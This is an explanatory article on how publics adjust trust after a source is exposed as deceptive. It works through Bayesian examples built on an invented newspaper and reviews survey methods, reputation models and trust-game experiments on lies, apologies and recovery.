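# How populations adjust their trust after discovering that an information source deceived them

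## What does it mean for a population to recalibrate its trust?

A population recalibrates its trust when its members revise how much they believe a source after learning something new about its honesty. The source may be a government, a laboratory, a newspaper, an online platform or an AI assistant. Most people cannot check most of what such sources tell them, so they rely on a general estimate of each source's honesty. When they learn of a long-running deception, many people have to revise that estimate at once. They have to decide how much to trust the source, the things they learned from it, and other sources like it. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and political scientists have each studied parts of this process, using terms that only partly overlap.

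### Trust and reliance

Trust here means the belief that a source will tell the truth or act as promised, and researchers usually measure it by survey. Reliance means acting on what a source says, or continuing to use it, whether or not one reports trusting it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots and similar machinery, likewise treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance, a behaviour, without fully determining it. An operator may trust an automated controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on those they distrust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry observes, though they still try to keep a safe distance.

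Philosophers usually take trust to involve more than a belief about how someone will behave. On an influential view traced to Annette Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. Katherine Hawley attributes the difference to commitment. In her example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone who has got used to eating a friend's spare lunch merely relies on the friend, but once the two have made a regular plan of it, a missed lunch calls for an apology. A newspaper that prints its stories as fact has made this kind of commitment, which helps explain why readers who discover fabrication tend to be angry. Survey questions about trust rarely measure this sense of betrayal.

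Trustworthiness is a property of the source, and people can misjudge it without being careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone trustworthy. If a newspaper hid its fabrications well, its long-standing readers' trust was justified but not well-grounded. Exposure, the moment when credible evidence of the deception becomes public, does not show that they were foolish to trust it.

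Calibration is the match between how far people trust a source and how reliable it is. Lee and See plot users' trust against a machine's true capability, with good calibration along the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* greatly overtrusted a faulty navigation system, which carried them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators who rejected useful automated controllers showed distrust. For a whole public, resolution and specificity also matter. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in quality. A public with poor resolution gives a careful newspaper and a careless one nearly the same rating. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts of a source, so that a reader can believe a newspaper's football results and doubt its investigations.

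### Deception, error and the single lie

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Lying is making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending them to believe it. The difference matters for judging a source. A speaker who says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, has not lied even if there are no weapons. A true statement, however, can deceive. When Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, she replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, although she went out with him the night before. A newspaper can deceive this way with genuine quotations.

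Systematic deception is repeated, intentional misleading by a source. It gives the audience more reason to doubt the source's other claims than an honest error or a single lie does. An honest error reflects on the source's competence, and often on only one story. A single lie shows that somebody was willing to deceive once, perhaps under unusual pressure. Years of fabrication suggest that the source is routinely willing to deceive and that its editors failed to notice or did not care, which casts doubt even on stories nobody has checked. Intent is usually the hardest part to establish. Without a confession or internal documents, people have to infer it from whether the falsehoods all favour the same party or vary in direction, as careless mistakes would.

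### One newspaper, four outcomes

Suppose a regional paper, the *Harbour Gazette*, invented interviews and documents for eight years with its editor's knowledge. Its best-known invention was that the local ferry company had covered up safety defects. An independent inquiry then publishes the evidence. At least four things may change, not necessarily together.

Belief in the stories is one of them. Before the exposure, 60 per cent of residents thought that the ferry company had hidden defects. A year later, 35 per cent still think so, although the *Gazette*'s invented story was the only basis anyone had for it. If the story had never run, perhaps 10 per cent would have suspected the company. The remaining 25 points are residual belief, which is belief that persists after its source is discredited.

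Trust in the *Gazette* drops from 65 to 25 per cent. Trust in other newspapers also drops, from 62 to 44 per cent, even though the inquiry found no fabrication in a large sample of their stories. Any part of that second drop caused by the scandal is spillover, meaning a loss of trust in similar sources that took no part in the deception. Sales of the *Gazette* fall only from 40,000 copies to 34,000, because no other paper prints the tide tables and the death notices.

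Residents have changed their beliefs about the ferry company too little and, if the scandal is what turned them against the other papers, their beliefs about those papers too much. A single measure of whether residents "learned their lesson" would hide both mistakes. The percentages also don't show whether the same people made both. Some residents may have kept believing the ferry story while others gave up on newspapers altogether, and the only way to find out is to survey the same people more than once.

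Perceptions of corruption and trust in politicians can also recover at different rates after real scandals. Solé Ollé and Sorribas, in *Trust no more?*, matched Spanish local corruption scandals from 1999 to 2009 with a 2009 survey. Residents' perceptions of corruption gradually returned to their earlier level, but the loss of trust in local politicians lasted longer. They attribute the persistence to side effects of the corruption, such as fragmented local government and strained budgets. If they are right, part of the lasting distrust was a response to continuing bad government rather than to the original scandal.

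### Too much or too little, compared with what?

A population overcorrects when its trust in a source, or its reliance on it, falls below the level that the evidence about the source warrants. It undercorrects when trust, reliance or the beliefs the source planted stay above that level, which probability theory can make precise. A trust survey can measure how far trust fell, but not how far it should have fallen. A fall to 25 per cent trust in the *Gazette* was too large if the evidence warranted 40 per cent, and too small if it warranted 10 per cent.

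The survey figure is also on the wrong scale. It measures the share of people who say they trust the paper, whereas reliability is the share of its claims that are true. If every resident believed that six in ten *Gazette* stories were accurate, a yes-or-no question about trust could produce almost any percentage, depending on how accurate each person thought a paper had to be to count as trustworthy.

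A fall in trust may even be an improvement. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. They trusted too much, and she argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". A low trust score can also reflect quite different attitudes. *Media Cynicism, Media Skepticism and Automatic Media Trust* (2025) distinguishes media scepticism from cynicism, and finds that sceptics judge the media independently of their political ideology and consume more news, from a wider range of sources.

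The benchmark for recalibration, the warranted level of trust, can change. Trust repair is what a source or a regulator does to restore trust after a violation, such as dismissing the editor and opening the archive to outsiders. If the repair is genuine, the warranted level of trust rises, and a public that doesn't change its opinion ends up overcorrecting. Ground-truth feedback, which is information independent of the source that shows whether the source's claims were right, would correct this.

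### How researchers measure the change

Researchers most often measure changes in trust with repeated surveys, asking the same question before and after a deception is exposed, either of new samples or, better, of the same people. Sometimes a scandal breaks during a survey, and researchers can compare people who answered just before with people who answered just after. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, sets out the conditions for this comparison. The most important is that the date of a person's interview must be unrelated to that person's opinions, but the two are often related. In the 2014 European Social Survey, older people and people outside the labour market tended to be interviewed earlier, and in 18 of 21 countries people who took more attempts to reach were interviewed later. An apparent drop in trust can therefore reflect only a change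 in who was interviewed.

A second kind of evidence is behaviour, such as newspaper sales, vaccination rates and the number of people using a service. These figures have the advantage of recording what people did, but many things besides trust affect them. Vaccination rates also depend on supply and school entry rules, and a count of a service's users includes people who check every answer it gives them.

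Laboratory games give researchers more control than they have in real settings, but are less realistic. In a typical game, one player sees a hidden card and sends a message about it, and another player earns money for guessing the card correctly. The experimenter can set how often the sender lies and choose whether to reveal the card after each round. Because the experimenter knows the sender's true reliability, they can directly measure whether the other player overcorrects or undercorrects, which is almost never possible with a real scandal. However, the players are usually strangers with little at stake and no habits of trust built up over years.

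Outside the laboratory, the difficulty is to know what would have happened without the exposure. Difference-in-differences addresses it by comparing the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one in which researchers compare groups that they did not assign at random. Take trust in newspapers other than the *Gazette*, in towns where the *Gazette* circulates and in similar towns where few people have heard of it:

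| Share who trust other newspapers (invented figures) | Before exposure | After exposure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns where the *Gazette* circulates | 62% | 44% | −18 points |
| Towns where it does not | 58% | 52% | −6 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −12 points |

The calculation is (44 − 62) − (52 − 58) = −12. As *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains, subtracting within each group removes lasting differences between the towns, and subtracting between the groups removes whatever happened everywhere in the period. Trust in newspapers fell by 6 points in the other towns, so by this reasoning it would have fallen from 62 to 56 per cent in the *Gazette* towns without the scandal. The scandal therefore accounts for 12 of the 18 points lost there. Those 12 points are the spillover, and nearly all of it is overcorrection, since the inquiry cleared the other papers.

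*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions behind this reasoning. The central assumption, parallel trends, is that average trust would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the exposure. The groups may start at different levels, as they do here, but they must not already be heading in different directions. Researchers commonly check whether trust in the two groups moved together in earlier years, although Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence. There must also be no anticipation. If rumours about the *Gazette* had already lowered trust before the first survey, the table would not include that part of the damage.

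A third assumption is that the comparison towns were not exposed to the scandal, which is false when the scandal is national. *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) shows that when both groups receive the treatment, the formula yields the difference between the two effects. Suppose the general decline was only 2 points, and the scandal lowered trust by 16 points in the *Gazette* towns and 4 in the others. The table would look the same, but the estimate of 12 points would understate the effect in the *Gazette* towns by a quarter.

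Often there is no earlier survey. In another study of Spanish scandals, Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro (2014) found markedly lower trust in local politicians in towns where a scandal had been reported than in similar towns where none had. They then ran the same comparison on towns whose scandals broke only after the survey, because low trust there too would have meant that something about scandal-prone towns, rather than the news of a scandal, explained the gap. The results supported the interpretation that the news lowered trust.

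### Where the measurements mislead

Other events can coincide with the exposure. Muñoz and colleagues give the example of the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice, which happened during the Bastille Day celebrations, so either could have contributed to a shift in French opinion that week. An exposure also sets off reactions, such as official statements and gleeful coverage by rivals, and a survey measures the combined effect of the exposure and these reactions. The timing may also be deliberate, since whoever holds the evidence can release it when it will do the most damage or when few people are paying attention. Difference-in-differences removes coincidences that affect both groups equally, but not those that affect only one, such as a factory closure in the *Gazette* towns in the same month.

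A single event is weak evidence for a general rule. Frese (2025), in *The case for multiple UESDs and an application to migrant deaths*, revisited a finding, based on fewer than 250 respondents, that Italians became less hostile to immigration after the Lampedusa shipwreck of 2013. Across 15 later shipwrecks and 101,940 survey responses, only one shipwreck produced a statistically significant improvement in the main analysis, and it was less than a quarter of the original size. Chance findings are common in this kind of before-and-after comparison. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million tests for effects where none should exist, in which standard methods found an effect more than twice as often as the nominal 5 per cent. Historical claims about how "the public" reacted to one famous exposure therefore deserve caution.

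Some people never hear of the exposure. If 60 per cent of residents in the *Gazette* towns learned of the fabrications and the rest were unaffected, an average fall in trust of 12 points means a fall of 20 among those who knew. Comparing informed with uninformed residents doesn't isolate the effect of learning about the fabrications, because people who follow the news already differed from the others. Comparing *Gazette* readers before and after the exposure is worse, because the most disillusioned have stopped reading it and those who remain will show a much smaller loss of trust. Disillusioned people may also stop answering surveys.

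Finally, what people tell a pollster can differ from what they do. *Do People Watch What They Do Not Trust?* (Tsfati and Cappella, 2003) found in four large samples that Americans who were sceptical of the media used less mainstream news and more news from outside the mainstream. That association is still compatible with many individuals watching news they say they distrust. Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. A subscriber who cancels after a price rise has stopped relying on the paper without distrusting it, and a resident who buys the *Gazette* for its tide tables looks like a loyal reader in the sales figures.

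## How far should trust fall when a source is caught deceiving?

Bayes' rule, a theorem for updating probabilities, can show how much trust in a source the evidence warrants. It combines how likely the source seemed to be honest before the evidence came out with how often honest and dishonest sources would each produce that evidence.

### From a false claim to proof of intent

Suppose a reader of the *Harbour Gazette*, the invented newspaper from the previous section, assumes that every newspaper is either honest or deceptive. Five per cent of an honest paper's claims are false, all by accident, and 30 per cent of a deceptive paper's claims are false, all on purpose. The reader starts out 95 per cent sure that the *Gazette* is honest.

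One of its claims then turns out to be false. The reader's confidence that the paper is honest should become

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30) = 0.76.

The fall from 95 to 76 per cent is moderate because honest papers make mistakes too, and the reader had good reason to think this paper was honest.

An inquiry now publishes emails in which the editor ordered the fabrication. An honest paper would hardly ever print a provably deliberate falsehood. Let the probability be 0.001, which allows for a rogue reporter or a forged email, against 0.30 for a deceptive paper. Confidence in the paper's honesty becomes

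(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 0.06.

This calculation starts again from 95 per cent, because the emails concern the same false claim. A reader who started from 76 per cent would count that claim twice and end up at 1 per cent.

The reader can now be fairly sure that the *Gazette* is deceptive, but its next ordinary claim is still true with probability 0.0596 × 0.95 + 0.9404 × 0.70, or about 71 per cent, compared with 94 per cent before the scandal. Even a deceptive paper prints mostly true claims, so a reader who believes nothing in it overcorrects. The 71 per cent also applies to old stories that nobody has checked, if the paper was deceptive when it printed them. But the reader should believe what the fabricated story claimed only as much as they would have if the paper had never printed it.

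Confidence in the paper's honesty has therefore dropped by 89 points, but confidence in its next claim has dropped by only 23. A survey question about "trust" could measure either, so a near-total collapse in reported trust doesn't by itself show that people overcorrected.

### How many true claims restore trust?

Recovery is easier to follow in odds. A 95 per cent chance of honesty is odds of 19 to 1, and the proof of intent divided those odds by 300. Each time someone independently checks a claim and finds it true, the odds rise by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, because honest papers print true claims somewhat more often than deceptive ones do. Returning to the original odds therefore takes ln 300 / ln 1.36, or about 19, verified true claims. The reader's confidence rises slowly at first, reaching 23 per cent after five verified claims, 57 per cent after ten and 86 per cent after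 fifteen.

An honest paper would have only a 38 per cent chance of getting 19 claims in a row right. A false claim with no proof of intent divides the odds by six and takes only about six true claims to offset. Because an honest paper would probably make such errors, it would need closer to thirty checks on average.

These figures are for one proven fabrication. Offsetting ten separate fabrications would take 187 verified claims, and a paper that fabricated for eight years could hardly recover through its record alone. A change in the source can restore trust faster. Suppose the owners dismiss the editor after a single proven fabrication, and the reader thinks that if the *Gazette* was deceptive, there is an even chance it is now as likely to be honest as any other paper. The reader's confidence in its honesty should rise at once from 6 to about 51 per cent, slightly higher than nine verified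 claims would bring it.

### When good behaviour proves nothing

The calculation so far assumes that a deceptive paper lies without regard to who is checking. Suppose instead that it can tell which claims outsiders will check, and is as accurate on those as an honest paper. Each verified claim then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the reader's confidence is still 6 per cent after 19 true claims, and more would not raise it. If the deceptive paper never errs on checked claims, a perfect record counts slightly against it, because an honest paper sometimes makes mistakes.

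Lasting distrust is rational in this case, and a public that still doubts the source after years of good behaviour may be neither stubborn nor badly informed. But the distrust should cover only claims that nobody will check, because the source's fear of being caught keeps it accurate on the others.

Real deceivers can probably anticipate only some checks. Restoring the original confidence takes about 41 verified claims if a deceptive paper foresees half of the checks, and about 106 if it foresees four in five. Surprise checks are therefore more useful than announced ones, and checks on old stories are especially useful if the paper had no reason to expect them when it went to print.

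Some evidence suggests that people lie selectively in this way. Tergiman and Villeval (2020), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, ran a repeated laboratory game in which investors could later detect some lies, while others remained deniable. When participants could build reputations, they told fewer detectable lies but as many deniable ones as before. An investor who judged them only by their detectable lies would have concluded that they had become more honest.

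### Building credit in order to spend it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) is the classic economic model of a source that may deceive. In it, someone must decide whether to trust a source that could be either a friend who always tells the truth or an enemy whose interests conflict with the listener's. The source can become credible only through its conduct, so an enemy has a reason to give accurate and valuable information as long as it gains more from keeping the listener's trust than from telling the best lie available. Once a lie would gain it more, the enemy does better by deceiving. The danger is therefore greatest when the stakes are unusually high or the relationship is about to end. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same sequence as typical of later models, in which a source builds trust, exploits it, and is not trusted afterwards.

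*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a numerical political example in which a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A more able rival is worth 1 in each term he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 in each term he follows the opposite one. The board believes there is a one-in-three chance that the rival shares its preferences, so for a single term it would choose the safe candidate.

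Over five terms, the board does better to appoint the rival for the first four. If he secretly opposes the board, he follows its policy for three terms to keep the post. A loyal rival does the same, so the board learns nothing, and its estimate of the probability that he is loyal stays at one third. In the fourth term, an opponent betrays the board with probability one half, and if no betrayal occurs, the estimate rises to one half. In the last term, an opponent who still holds the post betrays the board for certain. A betrayal in any term reduces the estimate to zero.

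With these payoffs, the board can expect a total of about 4.2 from the candidate who is probably disloyal, compared with 2.5 from the safe one. A betrayal in the fourth term would therefore not show that the appointment was a mistake.

In Sobel's model, one lie ends all trust because a friend never lies. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, assume instead that even the trustworthy type misleads occasionally. One of their examples is a health agency that wants the public to take precautions even when the risk of infection is low. In the equilibrium that is best for the source, an opportunist with a very high reputation always raises the alarm, and the public still follows its advice because the source is so likely to be the trustworthy type. When an alarm proves false, the source's reputation falls, but not to zero, and the source can rebuild it.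 Whether one exposed lie should destroy trust therefore depends on how often trustworthy sources lie.

How far trust should fall also depends on whether people can tell a lie from a mistake. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extend Sobel's model to sources whose own information is imperfect, such as financial gurus. Because a wrong forecast may be an honest mistake, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". In the *Gazette* example, this distinction accounts for the difference between 76 and 6 per cent. Without the emails, the editor could have passed off each fabrication as an error.

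### Judging a claim and its source together

In the worked example, somebody had checked the *Gazette*'s claims. Usually nobody has, and readers judge the source partly by whether its claims sound plausible. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model of this in 2003. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with a later model by Erik Olsson.

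In Bovens and Hartmann's model a reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one answers at random. Let h be the prior probability of the claim, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway. After the source makes the claim,

probability of the claim = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

probability that the source is reliable = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a].

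Suppose a reader thinks it 10 per cent likely that the ferry company hid safety defects and 80 per cent likely that the *Gazette* is reliable. If *a* is one half, the paper's surprising story raises the reader's belief in the defects to 50 per cent and lowers their confidence in the paper to 44 per cent. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found experimental support for this model as a description of how people revise their view of a source.

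The model has two obvious faults as a guide to what people should believe after a deception. It assumes that a reliable source never errs, so a single proven falsehood reduces the probability of reliability to zero, even if it was an innocent mistake. It also assumes that an unreliable source makes claims at random, so it can't represent a consistent liar, whose claims are false more often than random ones.

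Olsson's model allows for liars, since a source's reliability can range from always wrong to always right. But a liar can still gain trust in the model by being consistent. Suppose a reader has no opinion on some question and expects the source to be right two times in three. The source, which always lies, makes the same false claim twice. After the first report, the reader believes the claim with probability 67 per cent, and the second report seems to confirm it. Belief in the claim then rises to 80 per cent, and the source's expected reliability rises from 67 to 70 per cent.

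Merdes and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Their agents received ten reports each, from sources whose reliability ranged from zero to one. Agents who revised their trust were hardly more accurate than agents who kept it fixed at about two thirds, and neither model enabled agents to recognise a systematic liar. When agents knew in advance how often claims of that kind were true, those using Olsson's model could sometimes identify liars, but their beliefs about the claims remained highly inaccurate in many cases.

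The method of updating also causes problems. If a reader revises both beliefs after every report and then treats them as unrelated, the result depends on the order in which the reports arrived, which is hard to defend as rational. Considering all the reports together removes this dependence on order, but then the reader's initial opinion of the source keeps its influence however many reports come in. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem without a record of past claims to compare with what happened. Long familiarity with the *Gazette* could therefore have raised readers' trust in it for eight years without giving them any evidence that it was honest.

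### When should one keep using a source one distrusts?

Whether to rely on a source depends on the stakes as well as on trust. A reader should act on a claim if the probability that it is true, times the resulting gain, exceeds the probability that it is false, times the resulting loss. If the source is 94 per cent accurate, the reader should act unless the possible loss is more than about 15 times the gain. At 71 per cent accuracy, the limit is about 2.5 times. It may still be sensible to go to a concert because the *Gazette* lists it, but not to stop taking a medicine because the *Gazette* calls it dangerous.

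Whether a reader should keep using the *Gazette* also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a true claim is worth 1 unit to the reader and a false one does 2 units of harm. The *Gazette* is then worth about 0.14 per claim, and a rival whose claims are true 85 per cent of the time is worth 0.55. The reader should switch only if the extra trouble or expense of using the rival is less than about 0.4 per claim. If a false claim does 3 units of harm, the *Gazette* is worth less than nothing, and the reader should ignore it even if there is no other paper.

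The 71 per cent is an average, and accuracy can vary widely between subjects. Suppose the paper has an interest in only a third of its claims, and a deceptive paper lies only about those. To reach 30 per cent false claims overall, with the usual 5 per cent of errors elsewhere, about 80 per cent of the claims in that third must be false. After the proof of intent, the next claim that touches the paper's interests is only 24 per cent likely to be true, while its tide tables are as accurate as ever. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists common interest and verifiable information among the reasons to listen to someone known to be trying to persuade. Both apply to tide tables, which the paper has no motive to falsify and any sailor can check.

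People may also ignore a liar as punishment. The proverb "fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me" suggests this policy. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) analyse it for a politician who depends on one well-informed official. If the politician would ignore the official permanently after one lie, the official has a reason to be truthful. But carrying out the threat would leave the politician with no information and the official with no influence, so both would rather renegotiate. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that no agreement immune to such renegotiation gives the politician an outcome close to the best possible one. To get honest advice, the politician has to compromise and sometimes choose what the official prefers.

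Boycotting a source can therefore make sense even for people who know that most of its claims are true, provided they have another source to use. A boycott is harder for a large public, because one reader's departure makes no difference to the source. Mathevet and colleagues therefore assume that each member of the public does what seems best at the time. If everyone does that, the public may keep using the source and fail to deter the next deception.

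### Can any response count as rational?

The 95 per cent starting point was arbitrary. A loyal reader might have begun at 99.9 per cent and a hostile one at 50, and Bayes' rule doesn't tell either of them where to begin. If people are free to choose their starting points, it may seem that any reaction to a scandal is rational for somebody. Repeating the calculation from other starting points shows how much depends on the choice:

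| Confidence that the paper is honest, at the start | After one false claim | After proof of intent | Chance that its next claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 77% | 89% |
| 99% | 94% | 25% | 76% |
| 95% | 76% | 6% | 71% |
| 80% | 40% | 1% | 70% |
| 50% | 14% | 0.3% | 70% |

The objection is partly right. After the same proof, one reader can reasonably remain 77 per cent confident in the paper's honesty while another has almost no confidence in it. Nobody can call either level of trust a mistake without knowing what the reader believed beforehand. But the readers differ much less about the next claim, and in every row it takes 19 verified true claims to restore the reader's original trust, because the evidence divided everyone's odds by 300.

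Readers can also disagree about the evidence. A reader who suspects that the inquiry forged the emails might put the chance of such evidence appearing against an honest paper at 0.05 instead of 0.001, and would stop at 76 per cent. That may be unreasonable, but the fault would lie in the reader's view of the inquiry. That view can be tested, since inquiries have track records too.

Some ways of adjusting trust are mistakes however much people trusted the source beforehand. Trust should not rise after proof of deception, unless honest sources are more likely than deceptive ones to produce such proof. Someone who puts the chance of forged evidence at 5% against a newspaper they like and 0.1% against one they dislike needs a reason for the difference other than their preference. Trust should not fall again each time another outlet repeats the same exposé. People also should not discount a newspaper's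 future stories while still accepting its old unchecked ones, if the same deceptive editor was responsible for both.

Trust that recovers only because time has passed is also suspect. If people can predict when the deception is exposed that they will trust the source again in two years, without learning anything new about it, they either trust it too little now or will trust it too much then. The exception is a source that changes in the meantime, for example because the people responsible leave.

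Researchers could also use track records to test whether a whole population adjusted its trust by the right amount. They could follow many exposed sources, check their later claims, and compare the share that proved true with the share people expected to be true. If people expected 30 per cent to be true and 70 per cent were, they overcorrected on average, even if each person's reaction was consistent with some prior belief. The test fails if the sources knew which claims the researchers would check.

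## Does trust recover after a lie in experiments?

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which researchers call the asymmetry principle. In his study, college students reported that bad events connected with nuclear power lowered their trust far more than good events raised it. According to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), Slovic attributed the difference to psychological tendencies that other researchers later named negativity bias. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004), which surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones.

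These results don't by themselves prove that people are biased. A concealed leak is much stronger evidence about how a nuclear plant is run than a year without an accident, because careless operators usually get through a year safely too. Even the unbiased reader of the *Harbour Gazette* needed many verified claims to offset one proven fabrication. To demonstrate a bias, researchers would have to compare good and bad events that are equally informative, and such pairs are hard to find.

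*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's judgements depended on how much they already trusted the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. But questionnaires about single events can't show whether trust returns when a source behaves well for some time. To test that, researchers need to watch the same people make repeated decisions.

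### A partner who cheats and then pays fairly

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested whether trust recovers after a lie. They recruited 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, through class announcements. Each participant played seven rounds of a trust game with the same unseen partner. In every round the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return.

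The partner was fictitious, and the researchers had fixed its choices in advance. It returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants who kept their money still learned what the partner would have returned, so everyone saw the same choices.

The eight conditions, with 30 to 39 people in each, differed only in the messages participants received. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a handwritten note promising to return $12, and the other half received none. Before round 3, the partner sent no message, a promise to return $9 in every round from then on, an apology, or both a promise and an apology.

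The lies were effective at first. In round 2, after the partner had broken one promise, deceived participants were still 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money than participants whose partner had cheated them without promising anything. The table gives the estimated effects from round 3 onwards.

| Effect on the probability of passing the money (percentage points) | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
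|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, without earlier deception | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Promise, after deception | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Apology, without earlier deception | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

In round 3, deceived and undeceived participants were equally unwilling to pass the money. As their partner began to pay fairly, the undeceived participants regained their trust much faster. Based on the estimated earnings, about 89 per cent of undeceived participants would pass the money in the long run, compared with 52 per cent of deceived ones.

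A promise from a partner who hadn't lied before immediately raised trust by 58 points. This advantage later disappeared because people who had received no promise came to trust their partner as much once they saw the partner pay, not because people lost faith in the promise. The same promise from a partner who had already lied raised trust by only about 7 points in round 3.

If the partner had been a real player, lying would at first have been more profitable than cheating silently. Averaged over the later messages, a deceptive partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one who cheated silently. In the next four rounds, the deceptive partner would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48, and would have lost its lead in just under three of them. A partner who expected the relationship to end before then would still have gained by lying,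 as Sobel's model of credibility predicts.

The participants seem to have reasoned similarly. When the researchers announced that round 7 would be the last, significantly fewer people passed the money, even though the partner had by then behaved fairly four times in a row. Some of the recovered trust was probably confidence that the partner wanted to keep the game going, rather than that it was honest.

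### How lasting is the damage?

Schweitzer told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the old idea that trust is like glass "isn't true." The experiment supports him when the untrustworthy behaviour involved no deception. Schweitzer and his colleagues also conclude that trust "never fully recovers" after deception, but their data can't establish that.

The long-run figure comes from extending a fitted curve indefinitely, and its standard error is 17 points, so the true long-run gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 70 points. The 36-point gap in round 6 is a much more precise estimate, with a standard error of 7 points. The experiment therefore shows that deception slows recovery considerably, but not that the damage is permanent. It also doesn't show that participants overcorrected, because they had seen only three fair payments when they chose in round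 6, which may be too few to justify trusting a proven liar.

The choice between keeping and passing may also exaggerate the difference in what people believed. A participant who cared only about money and expected either $9 or nothing should have passed if they thought the chance of getting $9 was above two thirds. If many people were close to that threshold, a modest difference in confidence would have changed many decisions. But participants also rated their trust after each round, and the ratings showed the same pattern.

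The false promises had persuaded more participants to pass in the early rounds, so deceived participants had also lost more money, which gave them another reason to be wary. Schweitzer and colleagues did not vary this loss separately, but they think deception did more harm mainly because it made the partner's intentions clear. Without a message, a participant might have attributed the partner's behavior in the first two rounds to thoughtlessness or a misunderstanding, which was hard to believe after two broken promises.

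A promise and an apology together may have helped somewhat. The estimates imply that about 73 per cent of deceived participants who received both would pass in the long run, compared with 86 per cent of undeceived participants who received the same messages. Each condition had so few people that this improvement could be due to chance. In the final survey, these deceived participants still rated their partner low for honesty, integrity, reliability and trust, with an average of 2.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 among the undeceived ones. The low ratings were partly accurate, since the partner had lied. People can therefore rely on a source again while still thinking badly of it.

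The game was unusually favourable to recovery. A participant who stopped passing money still saw every fair payment, whereas a reader who cancels a newspaper subscription doesn't see whether the paper has improved. The pairs were also strangers, and Schweitzer and colleagues expect a betrayal to do more damage in an established relationship. A two-person game also leaves out much of what happens in a large population, where people hear different accounts of a deception and influence one another.

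### Apologies and denials

The apology in this experiment had no significant effect, with or without earlier deception, perhaps because it was a poor one. The note said the partner was sorry for taking so much, but it did not mention the broken promises, explain them or offer any money back. The researchers also ran the two apology-only conditions later than the other six, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. In 1999, Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan had found that apologies and offers of penance did restore cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they both cooperate.

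Whether an apology or a denial restores more trust seems to depend on the offence. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked participants to act as managers hiring an employee and showed them a recorded interview with a candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Participants trusted her more when she apologised than when she denied the accusation if it was of incompetence, but the reverse was true if it was of dishonesty. Members of the same team found this pattern again in 2006 and 2007.

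An apology admits guilt and expresses an intention to do better. Admitting incompetence does little harm to trust, because capable people make mistakes and can learn from them. But an admission of dishonesty is strong evidence of bad character, whereas a denial leaves room for doubt. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, explained in Washington University in St. Louis' *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give a breach of integrity more weight than any later show of repentance.

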